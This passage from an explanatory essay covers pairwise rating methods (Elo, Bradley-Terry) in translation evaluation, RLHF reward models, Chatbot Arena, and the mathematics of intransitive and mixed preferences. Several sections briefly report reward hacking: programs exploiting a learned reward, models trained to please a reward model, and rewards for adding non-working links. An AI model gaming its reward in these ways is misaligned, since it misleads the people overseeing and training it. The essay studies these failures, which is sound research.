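In 2016 the organisers tried a method called direct assessment alongside the official ranking. Judges saw one translation at a time next to the human reference and marked from 0 to 100 how well it expressed the same meaning. The food researchers whom Bradley quoted had called such scales a "rubber yardstick". To correct for this, the organisers converted each mark into its distance from that judge's average, measured in that judge's standard deviations. They also planted translations in which a random phrase replaced some of the words, and discarded the work of anyone who did not reliably mark these lower. Of the 1,307 crowdworkers who judged meaning, 735 passed this check.

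Bojar and colleagues saw two weaknesses in ranking. Pairwise results show which of two programs is better but not whether either is good. Showing several translations together also favors programs that often appear beside bad ones. Graham (2016), in *Direct Assessment*, a talk at the same conference, added practical objections. Ranking took about eight hours of judging for each program entered, and direct assessment took about two and a half. Crowdworkers could also do all the judging for translations into English, which would free the researchers for languages with too few crowdworkers.

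The two methods gave nearly the same results. In seven language pairs, the correlation between the programs' average marks and their TrueSkill ratings ranged from 0.92 to 0.997. *Results of the WMT17 Metrics Shared Task* (Bojar, Graham and Kamran, 2017) reported that direct assessment became the official method in 2017. The contest therefore dropped game ratings because of their cost and possible bias, not because the rankings had proved wrong. The agreement also supports the assumption of one scale, at least for translation, because an average mark doesn't depend on which rivals a program met. However, the correlations may overstate the agreement, since some contests included a very weak program that any method would put last.

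Pairwise comparison was still used for narrower purposes. In 2017 the organisers had too few marks in five language pairs to score single sentences reliably, so they turned the marks back into pairwise results. If two translations of a sentence were more than 25 points apart, the higher one counted as the winner. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) re-examined a claim that a program had matched human translators. It went back to ranking with TrueSkill because that method let judges see the sentences before and after the one they were judging. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) tested side-by-side judging again, but on only five pairs of programs per language pair, because comparing every pair would have taken too much time and money.

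### Rewards from pairs of video clips

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used the same kind of mathematics as game ratings to train AI. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to increase a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. A game's score can serve as the reward, but it is hard to write a formula for a good backflip. The researchers instead had people watch pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and choose the one that showed better behaviour. A network learned to predict these choices, and its predictions became the reward. With about an hour of such feedback, a simulated robot learned to do backflips.

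People found comparisons easier to give than numerical scores in some tasks, and the comparisons were just as useful for learning what people wanted. Each choice typically took three to five seconds. Contractors judged several hundred to several thousand pairs for each task.

The network gives a reward r to every moment in a clip, and the clip's total reward, R, plays the part of a rating. The predicted chance that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

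P = e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂))

This is the Bradley-Terry model with R as the score. Training then minimises the loss

loss = −Σ [μ₁ log P + μ₂ log(1 − P)]

where the sum runs over all the comparisons. If the person chose clip 1, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0, and the reverse if they chose clip 2. If they called the clips equally good, both are 0.5. Suppose the clips have total rewards of 3 and 2, so that P is 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the person chose clip 1, 1.31 if they chose clip 2, and 0.81 if they called it a tie. A tie therefore pulls the two totals together, as a draw does for two chess ratings.

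Christiano and colleagues wrote that a difference in predicted reward gives the probability that a person will choose one clip over another, just as a difference in Elo points gives the probability that one chess player will beat another. They also traced the formula to the Luce-Shepard choice rule, which the psychologists Duncan Luce and Roger Shepard developed in the 1950s. Under this rule, the probability that a person picks an option equals its strength divided by the total strength of all the options. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry model. The odds between two options stay the same whatever else is available, so researchers can use a score learned from one pair to predict the choice in another.

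They made one change to the formula, assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. The predicted chance becomes 0.05 + 0.9P, which always lies between 5% and 95%. Without this allowance, the model would predict almost no mistakes when one clip is far better, although anyone can press the wrong button. If one clip leads by five units of reward and the person chooses the other, the loss is 5.0 under the original formula and 2.9 with the allowance. With the allowance, the loss can never exceed 3.0 however large the gap, so a few slips have less influence on the reward.

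Christiano and colleagues defined preferences as "generated by" a reward function if a person always prefers the clip with the higher total reward. This condition expresses the assumption of a single scale, and preferences that meet it are necessarily transitive. The researchers did not measure how closely the contractors' choices met it. They also excluded answers in which contractors said they could not compare two clips, which may be the cases that a single scale fits worst.

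In their paper, Christiano and colleagues do not discuss whether the contractors shared a common standard. They refer to a single "human overseer", although several contractors gave the feedback, and the formula has no term for differences between contractors. They mention that the reward changes as new comparisons come in, and they chose training methods that could cope with this, but they did not consider that a person's own standard might change.

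They also chose which clips to compare by training several copies of the reward network and asking people about the pairs on which the copies disagreed most. As in the translation contest, uneven selection was meant to save effort, but in some tasks it made the results worse.

Finally, they recognised that a program can learn to earn a high reward without doing what people want. They found that collecting new comparisons throughout training kept the program from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. Chess players can also inflate their ratings without getting better at the game, but they have to look for ways to do it, whereas reinforcement learning searches for high scores automatically.

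Language model developers later applied the same formula to written answers. Some also use direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on pairs of compared answers without a separate reward model.

### Anthropic's Elo scores

The AI company Anthropic used this mathematics both to train language models and to rank them. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell and colleagues, 2021) compared five models, from about 200 million to 52 billion parameters, and variants of the two largest. Crowdworkers talked to two models at once and chose the more helpful and honest answer at each turn. The researchers randomised which answer appeared first and slowed the faster model to match the slower one, so that speed would not reveal which model was which. They collected about 6,000 comparisons.

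They used these to calculate what they called Elo scores, which they explained by reference to chess. They fitted all the scores at once instead of using Elo's updating rule. The fit used the same loss they used to train reward models, which amounts to a maximum likelihood fit of the Bradley-Terry model. On their scale, a lead of 100 points meant winning 64% of comparisons.

The scores rose steadily with model size up to 13 billion parameters and then hardly changed between 13 and 52 billion. Askell and colleagues did not believe that the two largest models were equally good. They blamed the judges, who had received only simple instructions and had an incentive to finish quickly. They may be right, but no one can tell from the votes alone, because the fit gives two models nearly the same score both when they are equally good and when judges can't tell them apart. Chess ratings avoid this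 problem because the rules of the game determine who wins, whether or not spectators can see why one player is stronger.

The researchers also noted that comparisons within the same conversation may not be independent. Each conversation produced three to five, and a bad early answer from a weak model could affect the later ones.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, put models and answers on the same scale. They gave the conversion

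difference in Elo score ≈ 174 × difference in reward-model score

which is the ratio between the two scales worked out earlier. An answer that leads by one unit of reward should therefore win 73% of the time, like a chess player with a 174-point lead. Bai and colleagues called win rates, Elo scores and reward-model scores conceptually "interchangeable". They kept separate names only to avoid confusing what crowdworkers had chosen with what the reward model had predicted.

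The conversion is exact for two answers to one prompt, but comparing two models requires averaging their scores over many prompts first, which can distort the result. Suppose model A's answers lead model B's by four units on half the prompts and trail by two on the other half. The average lead is one unit, which converts to a win rate of 73%. But A would win 98% of the first half and 12% of the second, or 55% overall. In Anthropic's experiments, the averaging seems to have made little difference. When Bai and colleagues recalculated the Elo scores from the reward model's choice in each pair, instead of from its average scores, the results were much the same.

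They also tested whether the reward model's scores gave the right probabilities. For a model trained only on judgments of helpfulness, the probabilities matched people's choices very closely. This is good evidence that the Bradley-Terry curve describes how people choose between answers, at least for answers like those in the training data. The reward model was less accurate when both answers had high scores, partly because good answers are harder to tell apart and partly because the training data contained fewer of them.

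The same curve did not predict the results of whole models as well. As training went on, Bai and colleagues converted the reward model's scores into Elo points and compared them with the Elo scores that crowdworkers' choices produced. The converted scores were much too high. They offered three possible reasons:

- The test conditions differed. The reward model scored single answers at the end of conversations that other models had written, while crowdworkers talked to the model from the start.
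- The scores might not be transitive. If A leads B by two units and B leads C by two, A should lead C by four, but Bai and colleagues expected the real lead to be smaller.
- The reward model might overrate the answers of a model that had been trained to please it.

They found that the difference in conditions explained a large part of the gap, but they did not measure the effect of transitivity separately. Their example is also milder than a cycle in which C beats A. A two-unit lead means winning 88% of comparisons, and a four-unit lead means winning 98%. If A beats C only 92% of the time, the order of the three models is still right, but the distances between them are wrong. This could harm a reward model more than a leaderboard, because training uses the distances as well as the order.

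In an appendix to the paper that called the scores interchangeable, Anthropic's researchers therefore doubted the assumption of a single scale. They also warned about stationarity, because the group of crowdworkers changed during the project and its quality probably improved. In 2021 the researchers had rated models that started every conversation from a prompt showing helpful behaviour. In 2022 they rated similar models, trained to behave that way without the prompt, and the Elo scores were closer together than before. They thought the main cause was a change in how the models generated text, but suggested that the crowdworkers might also have come to expect more after using better models.

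Bai and colleagues let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that a variety of opinions would make the data more valuable. Early in the project, about 20 people produced roughly 80% of the comparisons, so the range of opinion may have been narrow. Anthropic's own researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of pairs.

The researchers did separate one difference in standards by collecting judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness in two datasets, because the two aims often conflict. A reward model trained on only one dataset did much worse than chance on the other, so it tended to prefer the wrong answer. A reward model trained on both did well on both. A single score per answer can therefore cover two aims if the reward model can detect from the conversation which one matters. A leaderboard that gives each language model one number for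 all conversations can't adjust for the conversation in this way.

Some answers also won for bad reasons. Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to reward honesty but did not expect them to check facts, and found that the workers often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. Training on such choices rewards a model for adding links, whether or not they work.

### Arena's launch and its change of method

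On May 3, 2023, LMSYS announced Chatbot Arena. In one week, visitors had cast about 4,700 valid votes on nine models. Vicuna-13B, which LMSYS had built, led with a rating of 1169, and StableLM came last with 858. The 311-point gap implies that voters would choose Vicuna-13B over StableLM about 86% of the time.

In the launch post, Zheng and colleagues wrote that a ranking based on pairwise comparisons should handle many models without needing data on every pair, place a new model after relatively few comparisons, and give a "unique order", in which any two models are either tied or clearly ranked. They chose the Elo system because they thought it could provide all three properties, and noted that Anthropic had adopted it too.

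A unique order requires transitivity. The launch post presented a unique order as a benefit of the method but did not address whether voters' preferences had one. The Elo system always produces an order, even if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because it gives every model a number and numbers can be sorted. The other two properties depend on the same assumption. A leaderboard can rank two models that have never been compared directly only if their results against other models predict how they would do against each other.

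As their one check, Zheng and colleagues published the actual win rate for each pair of models next to the rate that the ratings predicted, and judged that the two matched "relatively well". The test was reasonable but small, because nine models form 36 pairs and each pair had only about 130 votes on average. With that many votes, an observed win rate can easily be off by 8 percentage points by chance, so a modest failure of transitivity would have been hard to see.

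The votes were also spread unevenly. LMSYS first matched models that it expected to be close in strength, then switched to random pairing to cover the models better. One model joined only near the end. Zheng and colleagues reported all this but did not discuss whether it affected the ratings. They planned separate rankings for different kinds of task, which suggests they knew that a single rating might not be enough. They counted only votes cast while the models' names were hidden, but otherwise did not discuss voters or companies that might try to influence the results.

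Anthropic had fitted its "Elo scores" to all the comparisons at once, while LMSYS updated its ratings after each vote, as chess federations do. LMSYS had trouble choosing K, since a small K kept the ratings stable but made new models' ratings slow to settle. To address this, it averaged the ratings over random reorderings of the votes. This method already assumed that the models did not change, because shuffling the votes removes any information about when a model improved.

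In December 2023, LMSYS replaced Elo's updating rule with a Bradley-Terry fit. Chiang and colleagues cited the advantage of having all the votes in one place and the fact that most models were static. They named fixed performance as the core assumption that separates the fit from the Elo system. To meet this assumption, they tried to keep each company's model fixed to a specific version, and began to list the versions of GPT-4 separately instead of combining their votes.

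Two models on the list, both from the company Perplexity, did not fit the assumption. They drew on current information from the web, so their answers could change even if their weights did not. Chiang and colleagues had suggested that the voters could change too, when the two GPT-4 versions received surprisingly different ratings, but they did not address this possibility in the new method's assumptions.

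The name "Elo" remained in use after Arena stopped using the Elo system. The December post still headed its table "Arena Elo Rating". Nearly a year later, *Towards Multilingual LLM Evaluation for European Languages* (2024) described Arena's results as "Elo scores". It compared them with results on a set of translated tests, to check whether models that did well on the tests also had high ratings. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) also used the term "Elo rankings" for leaderboards of this kind. The name can mislead a reader who knows chess, because in Arena's fit a vote from last year counts as much as one from yesterday, unless the operators decide otherwise.

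*Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* rated models on individual preferences, such as concise answers or humour, as well as overall. GPT-4 had the highest overall rating but did not lead on every preference, and some models' ranks changed drastically depending on the preference. A single rating averages over these differences, so it depends on how many voters want each quality.

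The table shows how each document dealt with the five assumptions.

| Document | One scale | Stationarity | Who meets whom | Common standard | Strategic players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2014 | Built in | Stated | Uneven pairing wanted | Differences treated as noise | Not mentioned |
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Stated as a condition | Stated for the learned reward, not for people | Uneven pairing wanted | Not mentioned | Exploiting the reward mentioned |
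| Askell and colleagues, 2021 | Built in | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Judges' limits mentioned | Models' identities partly hidden |
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | Doubted in an appendix | Change of judges mentioned | Not mentioned | Left to judges on purpose | Exploiting the reward mentioned |
| Zheng and colleagues, May 2023 | Wanted, as a "unique order" | Not mentioned | Uneven pairing reported | Not mentioned | Models' names hidden |
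| Chiang and colleagues, December 2023 | Built in | Stated for models | Raised as a possible source of unfairness | Change of voters raised | Unannounced changes to models mentioned |

### From chatbots to code, science and ideas

Arena-style ranking soon spread beyond general conversation. Arena added leaderboards for building websites, interpreting images and creating images. Copilot Arena, which opened in late 2024, showed programmers two pieces of code from different models inside their editor and recorded which one they accepted. SciArena, which the Allen Institute for AI launched in 2025, asks researchers to compare answers to questions about the scientific literature.

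These arenas change who judges and what they judge. A programmer who accepts a piece of code has to work with it afterwards, so the choice has consequences for them, which a vote on a chatbot's answer usually doesn't. A researcher may spot a false claim that a casual visitor would miss. Separate leaderboards also relax the assumption that one scale covers every task, since a model can rank high for code and low for images, but each leaderboard still gives every model a single number.

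Other developers have replaced human voters with AI models. Google's AI co-scientist, announced in February 2025, generates research hypotheses and ranks them in an Elo tournament. Each new hypothesis starts at 1200. An LLM judge compares hypotheses in pairs, with simulated debates for the leading ones, and the system uses the ratings to decide which ideas to develop further. Google's researchers checked the ratings against difficult science questions with known answers and found that higher-rated answers were more often correct. A new hypothesis has no known answer to check against, so its rating reflects only how often the LLM judge preferred it to the system's other ideas.

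Arena collected 4,700 votes in its first week. It has since grown from a university project into a company, and in January 2026 it reported more than five million monthly users in 150 countries, who held about 60 million conversations a month.

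## Mathematical results on ratings whose assumptions fail

Sixty million conversations a month can make the random error in Arena's ratings very small, but they don't fix the ratings if one number per model can't describe the results. The maximum likelihood fit still produces ratings in that case, and they look like any other ratings.

The ratings are still informative because the fit reproduces each player's total wins, as in the earlier three-player example. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) proves the same for reward models, where an answer's predicted average win rate against the other answers in the training data equals its actual average. Predictions for single pairs can still be far off. When the model is wrong, a rating therefore summarizes how often a player won against a particular mix of opponents, and a different mix can give a different rating.

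### Cycles and schedules

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 80% of the time, as in a noisy version of rock-paper-scissors. If all three pairs play equally often, each player wins half of its games. The fit therefore gives all three the same rating and predicts 50% for every pair, which is wrong by 30 percentage points.

Now suppose that A and C never meet. The model then has only two rating gaps to fit to two results, so it matches both exactly. Odds of 4 to 1 correspond to 241 Elo points for each gap, which puts A 482 points above C. The ratings therefore predict that A would win 94% of games against C, but the true figure is 20%. This error can't be detected from the data, because the ratings fit every result that was observed.

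Between these extremes, the gap between A and C depends on how often they meet.

| A–C games for every ten A–B and ten B–C games | A's rating minus C's | Predicted chance that A beats C | True chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +482 | 94% | 20% |
| 1 | +349 | 88% | 20% |
| 5 | +106 | 65% | 20% |
| 10 | 0 | 50% | 20% |
| 20 | −85 | 38% | 20% |

Playing more games on the same schedule would narrow the margin of error without correcting the gap. An organiser could also decide who wins by choosing which pair to leave out. If A and B never play each other, B finishes 482 points above A, and if B and C never play each other, C finishes 482 points above B.

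Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, proved two results about such cases. Both concern the ratings at which the expected Elo update is zero, given fixed true win probabilities and a fixed schedule. These ratings are also the maximum likelihood fit. If a chain of games links every player to every other, exactly one such set of ratings exists, up to adding the same number to everyone's rating, however badly the Bradley-Terry model fits. But unless the model is exactly right, at least two schedules give different ratings.

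The proof of the second result generalises the 482-point example. If the games form a chain with no loops, the fit reproduces the results of every pair that played, and the gap between two players is the sum of the log-odds along the chain between them. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, every route from one player to another gives the same sum. If two routes give different sums, the gap depends on which route the schedule uses.

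The condition is stricter than transitivity. In one of Hamilton and colleagues' examples, three players can choose only rock or scissors, and a coin decides draws. The first plays rock 90% of the time, the second 50% and the third 10%. The first beats the second 70% of the time, the second beats the third 70%, and the first beats the third 90%. The results contain no cycle, so the order is clear. But two steps of 70% add up to a gap of 294 points, while the direct result of 90% implies 382. The ratings therefore depend on the schedule here too, although the order does not. Bai and colleagues suspected a similar mismatch in their reward-model scores, but with the direct lead smaller than the sum of the steps.

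Hamilton and colleagues also propose a way to measure the problem. They split the table of log-odds into the part that ratings can reproduce and a leftover cyclic part, and calculate

I = (1 + size of the cyclic part) / (1 + size of the reproducible part)

where the size is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The 80% cycle scores 4.4 and the rock-and-scissors players 0.31. Anything above 1 counts as mainly cyclic. The measure needs a good estimate of the win rate for every pair, which is the very data that ratings are supposed to make unnecessary. In simulations with three players, it took more than a thousand games per pair to settle, although it showed much sooner which side of 1 the answer was on.

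Arena's correction for pairs that it selects more often removes much of the dependence on the schedule. In the cycle above, it would return every row of the table except the first to a three-way tie. It cannot correct for pairs that never meet, and a tie still doesn't show who beats whom. Hamilton and colleagues also assume a fixed schedule in their results. They suggest that dependence on the schedule explains why ratings may fail to settle when organisers choose pairings by the current ratings, as the translation contest did.

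For a reward model, the language model that writes the answers determines how often each kind of answer is compared. Suppose A, B and C are now three kinds of answer, and judges prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 80% of the time. If the language model writes each kind a third of the time, the three scores are equal. If it writes A and B 45% of the time each and C only 10%, most comparisons between different kinds are between A and B, and A's score is 0.89 units (155 Elo points) above B's. Munos and colleagues prove that the scores depend on how often each kind is written whenever Bradley-Terry does not fit the preferences exactly. A reward learned from one model's answers may therefore be wrong for another model, or for the same model later in training, even if the judges have not changed.

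### Judges who want different things

A population of judges can also violate the model's assumptions without producing a cycle. Suppose 55% of voters rank A over B over C, and the other 45% rank B over C over A. A wins both of its head-to-head votes with 55%, so it is the Condorcet winner, the candidate who beats every other one by majority. But all the voters prefer B to C, so if the three pairs come up equally often, B wins 72.5% of its comparisons, A wins 55% and C wins 22.5%. The fitted ratings put B first, 92 Elo points above A, and C last, 172 points below A.

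| Pair | Actual share of votes | Share predicted by the fit |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55% | 37% |
| A against C | 55% | 73% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this is a general rule. Their result covers any hidden context, meaning anything that affects a judge's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the judge is or which instructions they followed. With unlimited data and pairs drawn uniformly at random, the fitted scores rank the candidates by Borda count, their average share of wins against all the others. The proof assumes the model can assign any scores, so it does not cover errors from a network too simple to represent those scores.

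The reason is short. Take a newcomer with score θ and add up its predicted win rates against everyone on the list:

f(θ) = Σ 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − θ_k)))

This sum grows as θ grows. When θ equals the fitted score of a candidate already on the list, the sum is that candidate's actual total of win rates, plus one half for the imaginary match against itself. A candidate with a higher total must therefore have a higher score. This is why the fit ranks players by points in Zermelo's balanced tournaments. The rule is harmless in chess because players compete for points, but with mixed judges it determines how much each judge's preferences count. It also means that, with equal schedules, a Borda count and a Bradley-Terry fit would have ranked the programs in the translation contest in the same order.

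A well-known weakness of Borda counts is that adding a candidate can reorder the others. If A and B are the only candidates and 55% of voters prefer A, A stands 35 points above B. Adding C puts B 92 points above A, even though no voter has changed their mind about A and B. This happens because every voter prefers B to C, but only 55% prefer A to C.

More candidates like C help B more. Let p be the share of voters who put A first, and let there be k candidates that everyone ranks just below B. A's average is p, and B's is (1 − p + k)/(k + 1), so B comes first whenever

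p < (k + 1)/(k + 2)

B needs a majority to come first when there are no extra candidates, but with one extra candidate B can come first even if almost 67% prefer A, and with three, even if almost 80% do. A company could benefit in this way by entering several slightly worse versions of its own model. A later section on manipulation reports how much such entries gain in simulations. For a reward model, the candidates are whatever answers the language model wrote, so many weak imitations of one kind of answer would raise that answer's score.

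Voters can exploit the same weakness. If the 55% who favour A claim to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 45%, C's rises to 50%, and A comes first with an unchanged 55%. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that annotators who want to influence a model therefore have a reason to misreport their preferences. The assumption that no one answers strategically is harder to defend when judges differ, because some of them can then do better by answering dishonestly.

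*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of collective decision rules in machine learning, likewise describes reward-model training as a voting rule that can pass over a Condorcet winner. It also repeats a caution from the researchers Jessica Dai and Eve Fleisig that results about voting do not carry over unchanged to language models, because an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can write endless answers and changes as the data come in.

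Whether B is the wrong winner is a matter of judgment. B is the first or second choice of every voter, and A is the last choice of 45%. Someone who wants a chatbot that few people dislike might prefer B. Majority votes also don't measure how much people care, as an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues shows. A company trains a chatbot on feedback from students applying to college. Most come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students with low incomes. Suppose mentioning the grant leaves 80% of the students worse off by one unit each and the other 20% better off by ten. Students gain 1.2 units on average, but 80% of the votes go against mentioning the grant, so the Bradley-Terry fit also scores it lower than leaving the grant out.

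Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the fit ranks options by their average benefit if the hidden context acts like noise that is independent for each option and has the same spread for all. This is close to what Thurstone assumed in Case V. They also proved that no method can always recover this order from people's choices alone. Replacing Bradley-Terry with another formula would not help, because the votes lack the necessary information.

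They illustrated the difference with simulated options whose average value rises steadily from 0 to 1. Options averaging below 0.8 have a fixed value, while those above 0.8 are worth either twice their average or nothing, depending on a hidden coin toss. An option worth 0.9 on average is better than one with a fixed value of 0.7, but its Borda count is only about 0.5, compared with 0.8 for the safer option. The learned scores followed the Borda count closely.

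### How often majorities form cycles

Judges with different standards can also create a cycle, even if each judge is consistent. Suppose a third of the judges rank A over B over C, a third B over C over A, and a third C over A over B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in the 1780s.

Near such a cycle, a small change in the mix of judges can change what a trained model does. Munos and colleagues describe three types of judge who each care about only one pair. The first prefers B to A, the second A to C, and the third C to B. If the first type makes up 32% of judges and the others 34% each, A has the highest score. If the shares are 34%, 33% and 33%, B does. In both cases the difference would be less than 5 Elo points, too small for anyone to notice on a leaderboard. But a language model trained only to maximise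 the score would always write A in the first case and always B in the second.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, calculated how likely cycles are. They required only that a score rank one answer above another whenever a majority prefers it. Such a score exists if and only if the majorities contain no cycle. Three answers have six possible rankings, and about 6% of random mixes of these rankings produce a cycle. Adding judges changes this figure only slightly. If all six rankings are equally likely, three judges produce a cycle 5.6% of the time, and a very large panel does so 8.8% of the time.

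The number of answers matters far more. Liu and colleagues proved that, with at least three judges, the chance of at least one cycle among n answers is at least

1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

for some positive constants c₁ and c₂, so it approaches certainty as n grows. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, describe this as what happens when the pool of annotators grows, but the theorem is about a growing number of answers. It assumes that each judge has a strict ranking of all the answers and that the judges' rankings are independent. In the simpler version, every ranking is equally likely. In the other version, judges follow the Luce model, which applies the Luce-Shepard choice rule repeatedly: they pick a first choice according to the answers' strengths, then a second from the rest, and so on. The strengths have to stay between two fixed limits,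 however many answers there are.

Liu and colleagues conclude that reward-based training cannot fully represent human preferences, but their assumptions support a narrower claim. Under the Luce model, a random judge ranks answer i above answer j with probability equal to i's strength divided by the sum of their strengths, which is the Bradley-Terry formula. The population as a whole therefore has valid scores, and the cycles arise because the panel is small compared with the number of answers. For a fixed list of answers with different strengths, adding enough judges would eliminate the cycles. In the simpler version, the whole population is split 50–50 on every pair, so a panel's majorities depend only on who happens to be on it. Real disagreement of the kind Condorcet described would persist with any number of judges, but these theorems do not show how common it is.

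Under the theorem, a single cycle also counts as failure, even if the score ranks nearly every other pair correctly. A second result matters more for training, which searches for the best answer. Liu and colleagues studied the chance that one of n answers is a Condorcet winner, meaning that it beats each of the others by majority. They found that this chance shrinks roughly as 1/√n for three judges, and almost as fast as 1/n for large panels. With three judges, a hundred times as many answers make a Condorcet winner about a tenth as likely. When there is no Condorcet winner, a reward model still gives one answer the highest score, although a majority prefers some other answer to it.

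A 2025 result by Jiancong Xiao and colleagues seems to contradict the Borda result. As Dong and colleagues report it, reward-model training respects majorities and Condorcet winners if a single evaluator labels each comparison. The labels can be treated as a tournament in which every pair of answers plays once, so the "majority" on each pair is one person's choice. An answer that wins all its comparisons has more wins than any other, so it also has the highest Borda count. If the labels contain no cycle, ranking the answers by wins puts them all in the right order.

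These are majorities within the recorded labels, which may differ from majorities among people. In the example with 55% and 45%, suppose a different random voter judges each of the three pairs. A comes first 30% of the time by winning both of its comparisons, B comes first 45% of the time, and otherwise all three tie. So B comes first more often than A, although most voters prefer A. A reward model also learns from many similar prompts, which averages over many judges and probably brings its scores closer to the Borda count.

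Weighting the comparisons can restore some of these properties. According to Dong and colleagues, Hollender and Kraiczy showed in 2026 that, with suitable weights, the Bradley-Terry fit follows the majority preferences when they are consistent, and that it never ranks an answer below one that every judge considers worse.

### The highest score and the best chance of winning

Even when Bradley-Terry describes every choice exactly, maximising the score can differ from maximising the chance of winning. Munos and colleagues give an example with three answers of strengths 1, 9 and 2. The scores are the natural logarithms of these strengths, or 0, 2.20 and 0.69. The second answer beats the first 90% of the time and the third 82% of the time, and the third beats the first 67% of the time. A language model that could write the second answer every time would do best by either standard.

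Suppose it can't, because whenever it writes the second answer it must write the first twice as often. This could happen if both come from the same habit, for example making a bold guess that turns out well one time in three. The third answer is then like a cautious reply that is always available. The two ways of answering compare as follows:

- Guessing has an average score of 2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 2.20 = 0.73.
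- The cautious reply has a score of 0.69.
- The cautious reply beats guessing with probability 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 2/11 = 50/99, or 50.5%.

Guessing has the higher average score, but people prefer the cautious reply slightly more often. Other numbers give a larger margin. If a guess scores 0 two times in three and 9 otherwise, it averages 3, but a reply that always scores 2 beats it in 59% of comparisons.

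The difference arises because a win counts the same however large the gap in scores. Raising the score of a lucky guess from 2 to 9 increases its chance of beating an answer with a score of 0 only from 88% to almost 100%, but it raises the average score of guessing from 0.67 to 3. Training on the average score can therefore favour a model that occasionally scores very high over one that usually gives better answers. The same effect can distort a win rate calculated from an average lead in reward, as in the earlier example of two models.

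A Bradley-Terry score measures how reliably people choose one answer over another. Nearly everyone would choose a correctly spelled answer over the same answer with a typo, so the gap in score is large even though the benefit is small. Maximising the average score might be reasonable if the score measured how much better one answer is.

The example depends on the restriction that ties the first two answers together, and preference training has a softer restriction of the same kind. Developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the model's answers become less like those it gave before training. Munos and colleagues show how a strong penalty could produce nearly the same situation. They use the example to argue for training directly on the probability of winning, which a later section compares with reward models in practice.

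### Answers that meet only one opponent

Arena's models are in far more comparisons than the thirty games that Elo wanted for an established chess rating. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, cite 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, or about 26,000 per model. In a typical dataset for a reward model, each answer is compared with one other answer once, so N answers produce only N/2 comparisons.

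Estimating N separate scores from random pairs takes a number of comparisons that grows at least as fast as N log N, which is about how many an efficient sorting method needs to put N items in order. The bound gives only the rate of growth, but for 100,000 answers N log N is more than a million, while the dataset would have 50,000 comparisons. The ordinary fit would fail anyway, because the 50,000 pairs share no answers and each has an undefeated winner, so they don't meet Ford's condition for fitting all the scores together.

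Reward models compute scores from features of the text, so two answers with similar features get similar scores. Many single comparisons between similar answers can therefore replace repeated games between the same two players. Sports statisticians use a related method to rate a new team before its first match, from facts such as its members or its budget. Versions with simple formulas date from the 1970s.

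Sun and colleagues proved that, as the number of comparisons grows, a neural network trained in this way comes to predict the right preference probabilities, and the differences between its scores become correct for most answers. The proof assumes that a true score exists and varies smoothly with the features, that choices are rarely almost certain, and that training finds a network close to the best one. They derived the formula by assuming that each annotator adds a personal bias to the true scores and that the differences between biases follow a particular bell-shaped curve. The result resolves the concern about sparse data only if judges share a common standard, so it doesn't apply to groups with opposite preferences.

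When judges do disagree, richer features can increase a reward model's error. Dong and colleagues split the model's avoidable error into two parts. One comes from features that fail to distinguish answers that judges treat differently, and the other from preferences that no score could reproduce. Richer features reduce the first part but can increase the second, because they reveal preference cycles that coarser features hid. In their experiments on simulated data and three real datasets, the total error was often lowest with a moderate number of features.

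Sun and colleagues also question whether a reward model needs correct probabilities. If a developer generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score, only the order of the scores matters, so doubling every score, or applying any other formula that preserves the order, leads to the same choice. They argue that a reward model should aim for order consistency, which means ranking any two answers in the order of their true scores. Annotators make mistakes, but if they make fewer when the true scores are further apart, a model that agrees closely enough with their choices will also get most of the true order right.

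This allows simpler methods than Bradley-Terry. Sun and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier to predict whether an answer won its comparison, without showing it the opponent, and used its log-odds as the reward. The classifier estimates how often an answer would beat a random opponent, so it directly targets something close to a Borda count. They compared the methods by choosing the best of 500 generated answers, using existing reward models in place of human annotators. The classifiers usually did better, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Since each simulated annotator followed a single score plus noise, the test does not show how either method handles judges with different standards.

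Reinforcement learning maximises an average score, so its result depends on the sizes of the scores as well as their order. In the example with strengths 1, 9 and 2, lowering the second answer's strength from 9 to 7 leaves the order unchanged. But the average score of guessing falls from 0.73 to 0.65, below the cautious reply's 0.69, so training would now favour the cautious reply. Two reward models that agree on the order of every pair of answers can therefore train a language model to behave differently.

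## Experiments on human and AI judges

The mathematical results describe how ratings go wrong when judges don't share one consistent scale. To find out whether real judges share one, researchers have to control what the judges compare and ask about the same items repeatedly.

### Tversky's gambles

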